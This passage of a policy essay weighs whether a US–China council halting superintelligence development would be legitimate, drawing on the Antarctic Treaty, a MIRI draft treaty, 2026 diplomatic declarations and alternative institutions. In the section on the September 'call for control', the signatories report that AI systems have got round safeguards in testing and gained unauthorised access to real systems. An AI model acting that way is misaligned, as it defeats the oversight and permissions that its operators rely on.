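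A promise to respect each other could also harm others. According to Beijing's account of the May summit, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States. China might well think that respect includes an American promise to stay out of its dealings with Taiwan, and Taiwan's people would have no part in the negotiations.

Sharing the gains would at least cost the two countries relatively little. If superintelligence raised world output tenfold, 1% of the increase would be about $1,600 a year for every person outside the two countries, well over half of Kenya's current output per head. MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain could include such a payment, and a treaty could make it a legal right. Under Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can give rights to states that are not parties to it, and if the parties meant those rights to be permanent, they cannot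 take them away without those states' consent. The payment would still give other countries no say over whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### A problem of feasibility or of legitimacy

Distrust mainly affects whether joint stewardship is feasible. A court can give joint custody to divorced parents who cannot stand each other, and their dislike does not make either less of a parent. But if their quarrels keep them from looking after the child, the court may take custody away. Likewise, the United States and China could have a right to lead without trusting each other, but only if they can do what they ask others to rely on them to do.

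This objection hardly affects mutual risk reduction, which exists because the two powers distrust each other, and a hotline that fails leaves third states no worse off. Open leadership can also survive the objection if other states can leave when the two powers fall out. Rules for all are more vulnerable. Suppose Malaysia gives up its large chip clusters in 2028 and the United States and China go back to racing in 2030. Malaysia then faces the danger it was trying to avoid, with fewer means of dealing with it. It could suspend the agreement after the breach, but it could not easily get its chips back. On Raz's test, Malaysians would have done better to ignore the council. The risk of breakdown therefore weakens the two powers' right to demand sacrifices that others cannot reverse, even if both intend to keep their word.

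Collusion between Washington and Beijing is a problem of legitimacy from the start, and more trust between them could make it worse. If the two governments trusted each other, they could more easily agree on a limit that protected everyone, but also on one that protected only their own companies. If other countries could read the inspection reports and send their own inspectors, they would have some warning that the arrangement was breaking down and some chance of noticing collusion.

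## Whether other states would recognise the arrangement

Nobody has yet asked other governments whether they would accept the United States and China as stewards of superintelligence. Recognition would mean acknowledging that the two countries hold the role rightfully. A government could obey them or stay silent without acknowledging this.

### Recognition, compliance, silence and refusal

| Response | What the government does | What this costs the two powers |
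|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Accepts their right to set the rule and enforces it at home | Little, because its own police and courts do most of the work |
| Compliance under pressure | Obeys because it fears losing chips, trade or protection | Constant monitoring and believable threats |
| Silence | Neither accepts nor objects | Little at first, but its support may vanish once the rule begins to hurt |
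| Open refusal | Rejects the claim, and may organise others or keep building | Sanctions, force, or a gap in the arrangement |

Suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret training programme and lose 40 in sanctions if inspectors caught it (the numbers are invented). The threat of sanctions alone will deter it if the chance of detection is above 10/40, or 25%. A government that recognised the council might also count breaking the rule as a loss of 6, whether or not it was caught, so a detection chance above (10 − 6)/40, or 10%, would deter it. If the country later learned to make its own chips and the sanctions hurt only half as much, the two figures would rise to 50% and 20%. A government that complies only because it fears sanctions therefore needs more inspection from the start, and is more likely to stop complying when the two powers no longer control the supply of chips.

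Outsiders can mistake compliance for recognition. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, retold Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia in a speech at Davos in January 2026. The greengrocer puts a sign with a party slogan in his shop window. He doesn't believe the slogan and only wants to avoid trouble, but a street full of such signs makes the regime look accepted until people start taking them down.

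Silence cannot bind a state to a treaty it never signed, but it can weaken that state's later objections. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had not objected for decades to a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. A government that opposes joint stewardship would therefore be wise to say so early.

### Do the two powers claim the role?

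Other states can recognise a joint stewardship only if the United States and China claim one. The idea that the two might run the world's affairs together goes back to at least 2005, when C. Fred Bergsten, an economist and former US Treasury official, proposed a "G2". He developed the proposal in a 2008 article, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, promoted a broader version in Beijing in January 2009. As Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011) summarises their case, the two countries were the largest economies and the strongest established and rising powers, and "they and only they" could provide the public goods the world needed. Supporters of joint stewardship now make much the same argument about AI.

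Bergsten also thought it would be "impolitic" for the two governments to use the term "G-2" in public, according to a critic published by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project on emerging powers. That may have been shrewd advice for coordinating economic policy, but it would be bad advice for stewards, because other states can hardly accept or contest a role that the two governments won't admit to having.

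Beijing rejected the idea of a G2 almost at once. In May 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao called the view that China and the United States would manage world affairs "baseless and wrong", according to China Daily's *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future* (2009). That November he told President Obama that China disagreed with a G2 and was still a developing country with a long way to go, according to China Daily's *Wen hopes for further Sino-US cooperation* (2009). But RIA Novosti's *Chinese premier plays down talk of 'G2' alliance with U.S* (2009) reports that he also said at that meeting that cooperation between the two countries could play a "unique role" in building a new political and economic order.

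Trump revived the term in October 2025, when he announced his meeting with Xi in South Korea by writing that the G2 would be "convening shortly". In Beijing the following May he told Fox News, "I call it the G-2." Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, replied within weeks that the world should not "be run by one or two countries", according to Bloomberg's *China's Former US Envoy Says Beijing Rejects Trump's 'G-2' Tag* (2026).

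China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already rejected a G2 when asked about it in March. He said that the United States and China had a significant impact on the world but that "there are more than 190 countries on our planet", as Business Standard reported in *China spurns G2 global co-governance, says world needs collective efforts*. He said China did not subscribe to "the logic of major power co-governance" and warned against bypassing the United Nations. CNA's *China rejects 'major power co-governance', warns against bypassing UN* interpreted the warning as criticism of American initiatives such as Trump's Board of Peace.

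China's conduct since then has been less clear. On 19 November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, in Shenzhen, and issued a joint declaration on peace. Wang called the meeting a landmark that showed the "sense of responsibility of major countries" and benefited the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026). Four days later a reporter asked whether making the format permanent would weaken multilateral bodies by leaving other countries out. A Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that China favours equality among countries large and small and does not seek spheres of influence. Hoje Macau's *Encontro* (2026) notes that he did not address the effect on those bodies.

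China rejects the title "G2", though it speaks of a special responsibility, and Trump, who uses the title, opposes global regulation of AI, so neither is claiming to be a steward. Beijing's refusal has lasted 17 years under two leaders, and it helps China seek the support of developing countries that would resent a club of two. If the two governments announced a joint council over superintelligence, other states would quote Wang's words back to China's diplomats at the United Nations, which Beijing says should be the centre of AI governance.

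### The call for control of frontier AI

Three days before Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, a group of other leaders published a short statement on the most advanced AI models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had taken the initiative, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the original text. Its signatories say that AI systems have recently got round safeguards in testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They ask for three things:

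- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

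The first 22 signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Besides the two Nordic initiators, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Together the 20 countries have roughly 500 million people, about 6% of humanity. Of the countries whose factories and equipment would matter most to a halt on superintelligence, only the Netherlands is in this group. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

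Neither the United States nor China signed. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, contrasts the request for shared institutions with the private channel the two powers set up the same week. The contrast is fair, but the signatories did not reject US–China leadership. Their text names neither country and welcomes other recent initiatives. It is best read as a preference for a wider body, stated before anyone had proposed a US–China council. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a typical reason for signing when he said that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

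A second declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Macron. Its signatories state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Bessent took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Some of the companies that Washington would have to restrain were thus willing to make promises to foreign governments in a declaration that Washington did not sign.

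### Why some AI powers stayed out

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the September list. South Korea was missing too. A missing signature may mean little, since France launched its own declaration with similar aims seven weeks later.

Britain may also have wanted to lead, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, both joined the Paris talks (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)), but neither country was among the six that signed. Afterwards Takaichi said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the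 AI* (2026). This suggests that Japan wants to exchange technical findings without committing to a common regulator.

India has argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. In The Tribune's view, India is keeping its options open, since it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply chain behind AI, and has stayed out of China's rival organisation. South Korea's position is harder to judge. Its government is sponsoring a competition among domestic companies to build a national AI model, and it might not welcome thresholds set just above what those companies can do.

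Deference to Washington may also help explain why Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign, because all three depend on the United States for their security. But it cannot explain their absence without another factor, such as a country's own ambitions in AI, because most of Europe also depends on the United States, and Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands signed.

### Middle powers and the global South

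Carney's lesson from his greengrocer was that middle powers had to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He also wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. He came close to rejecting in advance any arrangement that two states make for everyone else.

Events in 2026 gave other governments reasons to listen. When the American export directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, users abroad lost two leading models through a decision their governments had no part in. Brookings concludes from this that a country relying on foreign models may remain formally sovereign while losing practical control of its hospitals, industry and defence. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the Trump administration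 also stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, even though Britain is a close ally, and lifted the block only on 11 October. During the block, Britain could not have checked the safety of new American models before release, however good its inspectors were.

Washington has also considered making other countries choose sides. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. According to the draft, a country that joins Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. A government that stayed in Pax Silica after receiving such a letter would be complying with it, so its membership would reveal little about whether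 it thought the United States had a right to lead.

The likely target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members and presents as a way for poorer countries to share in the technology. Membership does not imply that a country wants to be led by Beijing, let alone by Beijing and Washington together. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and signed the American Pax Silica declaration, and its president signed the September call. A country with almost no AI industry can reasonably seek benefits from all of these groups.

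African governments have been similarly open to several partners. The African Union endorsed an AI strategy for the continent in 2024 and wants a part in writing global rules. Kenya and South Africa also sought a say by signing the September call, as did Sierra Leone by taking part in the Paris talks. The Pew surveys found that many Africans trust both powers to regulate AI, so African governments might face less resistance at home than European ones if they accepted American and Chinese leadership. They would still want to know how they would benefit. The September signatories promised to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and a halt that let American and Chinese companies keep their existing models would widen that gap.

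### How states could refuse

A government that wanted to refuse could do so in several ways, and most of them stop well short of building a superintelligence.

Europe could build up its own capacity. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and the hope of another €20 billion from investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Europe would plainly lose a spending race, but it could undermine a halt without winning one, since the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $1 billion on the earlier rough estimate.

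Countries that supply essential equipment could threaten to withhold it. Brookings advises against using such threats to apply pressure, and expects that even a peaceful effort to become independent could lead Washington to restrict access to chips or bring up its military alliances. Supplier states would therefore be more likely to use their leverage to join the council than to break it.

Weaker states could turn to the General Assembly, where the two powers have two of the 193 votes and no veto. The Assembly cannot order them to disband a council, but it can condemn one every year. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the council's rules bind anyone else, as it did on nuclear weapons in 1994. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they give governments under pressure a respectable reason to refuse.

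The most dangerous way for a state to refuse recognition is to shelter prohibited work. Some countries earn money by registering foreign ships under light rules, and a government might likewise offer AI developers cheap electricity and little oversight. As more countries obeyed a ban, those developers would pay more for a haven because they would have fewer places to go. Suppose each of the 191 other UN members had an independent 1% chance of becoming one. The probability of at least one haven would be 1 − 0.99^191, or about 85%. Most of those countries lack the power supply and chips, so perhaps only 40 could host the work, but the probability would still be about 33%.

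This is the difficulty with the MIRI researchers' expectation that nearly all states would join once they understood the danger. That level of participation would be a success for most treaties, but it might not be enough here. Scher and colleagues know this, so their draft includes sanctions and force. Their expectation also depends on governments coming to share a belief that many do not hold now. In October around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. A few days earlier the European Union's technology chief had said that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with the risk of rogue AI. If a serious accident changed such minds, Scher and colleagues could well be right about most countries. But governments that wanted a halt out of fear might still not want the United States and China in charge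 of it.

### The Antarctic precedent

Other states have accepted self-appointed custodians before. On 1 December 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty and took charge of a tenth of the world's land, though no one else had asked them to. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and smaller states such as Chile, Belgium and New Zealand. All twelve had sent scientists to the continent during an international research year in 1957–58.

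The Antarctic Treaty's rules first restrained the twelve states that wrote it. The treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans nuclear explosions there. It sets aside the territorial claims of seven of the twelve without settling them. Each state with a vote may inspect any other state's stations at any time. Any UN member may join, but a new member gets a vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, which in practice has meant paying for expeditions or a station. The original twelve keep their votes whether or not they do such research.

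Malaysia challenged the Antarctic Treaty system in 1982. Its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that uninhabited lands belonged to the international community, as the deep seabed did. He proposed that either the United Nations administer Antarctica or the countries already there act as trustees for all nations. His timing was good because the treaty's members had begun to negotiate rules for mining, and poorer countries feared that those members would divide the continent's minerals among themselves. The Assembly took up the question in 1983 and ordered a study. From 1985 it passed resolutions that criticised the system, including calls to exclude South Africa's apartheid government from treaty meetings. Most treaty members refused to take part in the votes.

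The quarrel then faded for several reasons. The custodians gave votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China in 1985, which deprived Malaysia of its most powerful potential allies. Australia and France turned against the mining convention in 1989, and two years later the members agreed to ban mining altogether, which left no mineral wealth to share out. Apartheid also ended. By 1994 the General Assembly could agree on Antarctica without a vote, and in 2011 Malaysia joined the treaty.

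The Antarctic Treaty is probably the best precedent for joint stewardship, since a small group of states acted without a mandate, faced an organised challenge and outlasted it. But the critics came round after the group had admitted more states and given up the minerals that others most feared it would take. A US–China council that kept its own most advanced models and promised to share power some day would resemble the Antarctic group in 1982, before it made those concessions.

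Circumstances also favoured the Antarctic custodians. Malaysia had no mines in Antarctica to close, whereas a halt would require countries to hand over chips they had paid for. Malaysia's refusal was harmless because it could not drill through the ice, so the treaty's members could wait almost thirty years for it to join. A council on superintelligence could not copy the Antarctic rule that countries earn a vote by doing substantial research, because requiring AI research would give governments a reason to build the systems the council wanted to prevent.

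### Unpopular or illegitimate?

How likely other states are to refuse depends on what the United States and China ask for. The two need no recognition to reduce the risks they pose to each other, and few governments would object. If they proposed a treaty and negotiated over it, most states would probably take part, because many have already asked for common standards and some form of verification. If the two alone ran a compulsory halt, I think most governments would complain but comply, at least while the danger seemed urgent and the two obeyed the halt themselves. India might well hold out, as it did over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the two powers reserved superintelligence for themselves, several capable states would almost certainly refuse openly, and some of those states have nuclear weapons.

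Other states' refusal to recognise the arrangement would not by itself make it illegitimate, because they could refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the United States and China have the right to impose it. In a town that quarantines travellers during an epidemic, one man might refuse to comply because he wants to go to a party. Another might refuse because the two richest families wrote the rule and no one else may check whether they follow it. Only the second man disputes who has the right to impose the quarantine.

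The same distinction applies to governments. If a state would accept a limit on training from a body in which it had a fair say but rejects the same limit from Washington and Beijing, it objects to the stewards. If it would reject the limit from anyone, it may simply dislike the rule. Germany and Kenya have already asked for standards and verification, so it would be hard to dismiss their refusal as a wish to build without restraint. India's worry about freezing the gap would also apply to a ceiling set by the United Nations, although it would have more force against a council whose members were ahead.

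How many states refuse to consent matters, as well as why they refuse. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can still be legitimate if a few rights-respecting democracies stay outside it. If most such democracies withheld their consent, the council would fail the consent part of their standard, even if a hundred other governments signed.

To find out why some states refused to sign, the United States and China could offer them the same limits through a body with wider membership. If those states then signed, their objection would have been to the two powers acting as stewards rather than to the limits.

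## Limited mandates and alternative stewards

A US–China council is easiest to defend when the only alternative is an unrestrained race to superintelligence. But under Buchanan and Keohane's comparative-benefit test, its legitimacy also depends on whether a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better. The closest candidate is the same council with better rules. If the United States and China could accept those rules without making a halt less safe, the danger of a race would not justify refusing them.

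### Six amendments to a council of two

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can make new decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues point out that this makes the limits hard to weaken. The council's membership is equally hard to change, because changing the governing structure requires an amendment adopted by consensus. Either founder could therefore keep every other country off the council permanently.

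Consent by treaty would answer the objection based on the equality of states. Under the draft, states already join by treaty, but the two founders can then change members' obligations without their consent. An amended version could require member states to ratify changes to the main articles and leave numerical thresholds to the faster technical procedure. This amendment would cause more delay than any of the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about two and a half years to go from the drafts of August 1967 to entry into force. Ratification would reveal very little secret information, because a parliament can debate a limit on training without seeing anyone's model.

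The draft also has no end date. Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause, for example, might be too short for researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence. That is a good reason to extend the halt, but not to keep the same two governments in charge of it. The treaty could let the halt continue while the two-member council expired after three years, when the draft already calls for a review conference. A wider council, with membership already set by the treaty, would then take over automatically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term applied to the whole treaty, so states that wanted to use it against the nuclear powers had to put the treaty itself at risk. Limiting only the council's term avoids this problem and addresses the fear that the founders would never share power. The two governments might cooperate less in the last months before the handover, but until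 then decisions would be just as quick.

Scher and colleagues' criteria for new council members are power or leverage over AI development, which would probably admit supplier countries such as the Netherlands but not Kenya. Elected seats, like those on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would do more to represent people who bear the risk but have no leverage.

Adding members makes a council less likely to act if every member has a veto. Suppose each member has an independent 90% chance of supporting a necessary measure. A council of two then reaches consensus 81% of the time, and a council of ten only 35%. If seven votes out of ten are enough, the measure passes about 99% of the time. A larger council could act more reliably than the present design, but only if the founders accepted that others could outvote them. They might accept this for decisions to tighten the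 limits or order an inspection, and keep their vetoes over decisions to loosen the limits.

The draft lets the founders invite selected countries to their discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. This weakens the secrecy objection to new voting seats, because if the founders would trust Japan with that information, secrecy is no reason to deny Japan a vote.

Outside audits address both the two powers' short record and the danger of collusion between them. Under the draft, the technical body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while a third country that raises a concern gets only the information the Council considers appropriate. The head of the technical body may publish findings if this might reduce the risk of extinction, but the Council appoints that person and can recall them. Auditors whom the founders could neither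 choose nor dismiss would be more credible, though they would also increase the number of people who might leak a dangerous method. Applying the draft's rule for its own inspectors, who examine code and data on site and may not take any away, would reduce that risk.

A right of appeal would stop the two powers from judging complaints against themselves. The draft's complaint procedure is quick, since the accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But an unresolved complaint goes to the Executive Council, where the United States or China could block any finding against itself, even though the same council could order Brazil to give up hardware. Scher and colleagues borrow much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they leave out its provision encouraging parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court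 of Justice.

The UN Security Council's experience suggests that a secretive body can function under independent review. From 2000 it froze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, without giving them a hearing. After the European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU's version of the freeze violated the right to a defence, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear complaints. From 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name from the sanctions list took effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee opposed it or the matter went to the full Security Council. An AI tribunal's rulings could take effect by a similar default. An order to stop a training run is urgent, so it would stay in force during an appeal, but an order to surrender chips would wait for the ruling. The judges would need to see some secret evidence.

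Sharing the benefits of AI would address the complaint that a halt would freeze the gap between countries with strong models and countries without them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The pools could fit the MIRI draft, since they could sit in monitored facilities and run existing models. The draft would also allow further training of those models up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22. A regional pool could use this allowance to adapt a published model to local languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that current models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. The pools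 would mostly require money, though inspectors would also have more sites to watch. But a country that receives chips still has no say over the limit, so sharing cannot replace the other amendments.

### Who decides when the halt ends

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the halt only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, as well as a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

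These are sensible conditions, but experts could disagree for years about whether the world had met them. The Executive Council would make the final decision, and its members would be well placed to gain from lifting the halt. The consensus rule would let either the United States or China stop the other from rushing ahead, but it gives no protection if both want to proceed. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders who feared a covert project might have to consider nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A council set up to halt the development of superintelligence could therefore end up controlling it, after other countries had given up most of their means of competing.

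A few months' delay matters much less in deciding whether to build a superintelligence than in stopping a dangerous training run. The treaty could therefore require a public finding by independent scientists, the votes of both founders and the approval of most other member states before anyone built one.

### Acting first and asking later

Suppose American and Chinese officials conclude that a dangerous system is only months away. Negotiating with more than 190 governments could take years, so the two countries might impose a worldwide halt immediately and ask for consent later.

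The United States and China can take the most urgent step, stopping their own laboratories, without anyone else's consent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would then need a couple of years to reach today's frontier. That is nearly as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to come into force, and frightened governments might move faster. If the danger comes from American and Chinese laboratories, the two governments have an excellent reason to restrain themselves immediately and probably enough time to seek everyone else's consent to further steps.

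They could lose that time. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result about sevenfold, which Scher and colleagues equate with around two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it, or the theft of a leading model, could suddenly bring a third country close to building dangerous AI. A temporary mandate to halt large training runs everywhere might then be justified.

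It would be hard to say when such an emergency had begun or ended. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so officials could declare an emergency at almost any time and would have no obvious moment at which to call it off. An emergency mandate should therefore end on a fixed date, and I think it would need at least these conditions:

- The United States and China halt their own training first, under the same limit.
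- They show their evidence to scientists from other countries before acting, or within days if there is no time.
- The mandate covers only large training runs, and inspectors seal chips without removing or destroying them.
- It lapses after six months unless two thirds of the other states it binds vote to extend it.
- An independent tribunal reviews what the two powers did and can order them to pay compensation.

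Six months should be enough to get the halt working, since the draft gives countries 120 days to move their large chip clusters into monitored facilities. The vote on extension is essential because governments seldom give up emergency powers they can renew on their own authority. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 45 years after Carter declared it.

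Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, emergency changes made by the head of the technical body lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The same rule should apply to the Council when it acts without other states' consent.

A mandate with all these conditions could still become permanent in practice. After six months, American and Chinese inspectors might be the only people who knew where most of the world's chips were, and other governments might vote to extend the mandate because they had nobody to take over the work. Those governments could more realistically refuse an extension if their own inspectors had joined the work from the first week.

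### Four alternatives

| Arrangement | Strongest case | Main weakness | Without the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency modelled on the IAEA | Almost every state could join, and no founder would have a veto on its board | Slow to create and unable to compel a great power | Could set standards, but not enter the leading laboratories |
| Multinational project | Countries would share control, so they would have less reason to race | Would build a system that perhaps nobody can control | Only as another competitor |
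| The United States and its allies | Accountable to voters and already ahead | China would keep building, and most countries would have no say | Possible without China while the lead lasts |
| Prohibition | The same rule for everyone | Gives up the benefits and still needs an enforcer | No |

*Look to the Skies*, an essay on aviation as a model for AI governance, recounts that OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA in 2023. It would inspect AI systems, require audits and limit how widely companies could deploy them. The IAEA's board decides most questions by majority vote. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A board that needed consensus could not have done this. But the Security Council then had to decide what to do, and if an AI agency reported the United States or China there, that country could veto any action.

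António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued in Barbados that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. According to allAfrica, he said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. He also conceded that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for power that is moving from states to companies.

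The UN has moved slowly. Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, according to Johnson. In Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That would be fast for the UN, but it may still be too slow to keep up with AI.

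*Look to the Skies* also doubts that nuclear-style inspection would work for AI, because the IAEA watches scarce materials and industrial plants, while software is easy to copy. This objection is stronger against controlling finished models than against limiting training, which still takes large numbers of chips. The essay recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization as a better model. It maintains common safety standards that national regulators enforce, and governments settle commercial questions elsewhere. Pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them. This system would suit AI that is already on sale but would be a poor fit for superintelligence, because regulators and airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes.

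An agency could do some useful work without one of the two powers. The IAEA, for example, operated from 1957 until 1984 without the People's Republic of China as a member. Countries that buy AI also have some influence. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". President Macron suggested AI companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to get access to markets. But such conditions affect only the models a company wants to sell. An agency could not learn what a laboratory in California or Hangzhou was secretly training unless the American or Chinese government let inspectors in.

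In a multinational project, many countries would develop advanced AI together, much as European states share the particle accelerators at the CERN physics laboratory. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement in which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first, and the plan failed. The countries leading in AI would face the same dispute over who gives up what and when.

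Without the United States and China, the project would probably be a weak competitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a European proposal for a "CERN for AI" costing €100 billion, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. If both countries joined, the project would have enough money, but sharing a superintelligence would not make it easier to control. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now for this reason, though a globally monitored project is among their suggested conditions for ending the halt. That order makes sense to me, because a shared project is much more attractive once researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

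Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for American and allied leadership. It discusses what the company calls transformative AI, which it expects by 2028, rather than superintelligence, but much of the reasoning applies to both. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping Chinese companies from getting restricted chips and distilling American models. It argues that democratically elected governments should be responsible for this technology, because an authoritarian government could use it to automate surveillance and repression that now require many human enforcers.

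Anthropic also argues that an American lead would be good for safety, because in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if America is far ahead. It notes that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results.

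Of the four arrangements, only this one could affect the frontier without Beijing's agreement, which is a considerable practical advantage. Voters could also remove a leading government that handled AI badly. Anyone who thinks repression is the greatest danger from AI has good reason to prefer this arrangement to one that gives Beijing half the votes.

But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to prepare. Suppose America is 18 months ahead and needs 24 months to learn how to control a superintelligence. It must then either wait while China catches up or go ahead unprepared. American companies also race each other, so a lead over China may not give any of them extra time. Stokel-Walker reports that the heads of rival companies backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace but did not help work out the details. China might respond to a growing American lead by racing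 harder or sabotaging American data centres. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

Under a prohibition, no one would hold superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to impose one now instead of waiting for another warning. A prohibition would treat countries more equally than American leadership or exclusive possession by the two powers, and would be easier to verify than exclusive possession. But if superintelligence could be made safe sooner than Scher and colleagues expect, a long prohibition would lead to many deaths that better medicine might have prevented. It also could not work unless both the United States and China took part.

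A prohibition still needs someone to enforce it and to decide when it should end. The MIRI draft gives both jobs to a two-member council. An agency with an elected board could do them instead, with American and Chinese inspectors doing much of the early work. The council's main advantage is that two governments could start sooner. A temporary council that handed over to the agency on a fixed date would keep most of that advantage.
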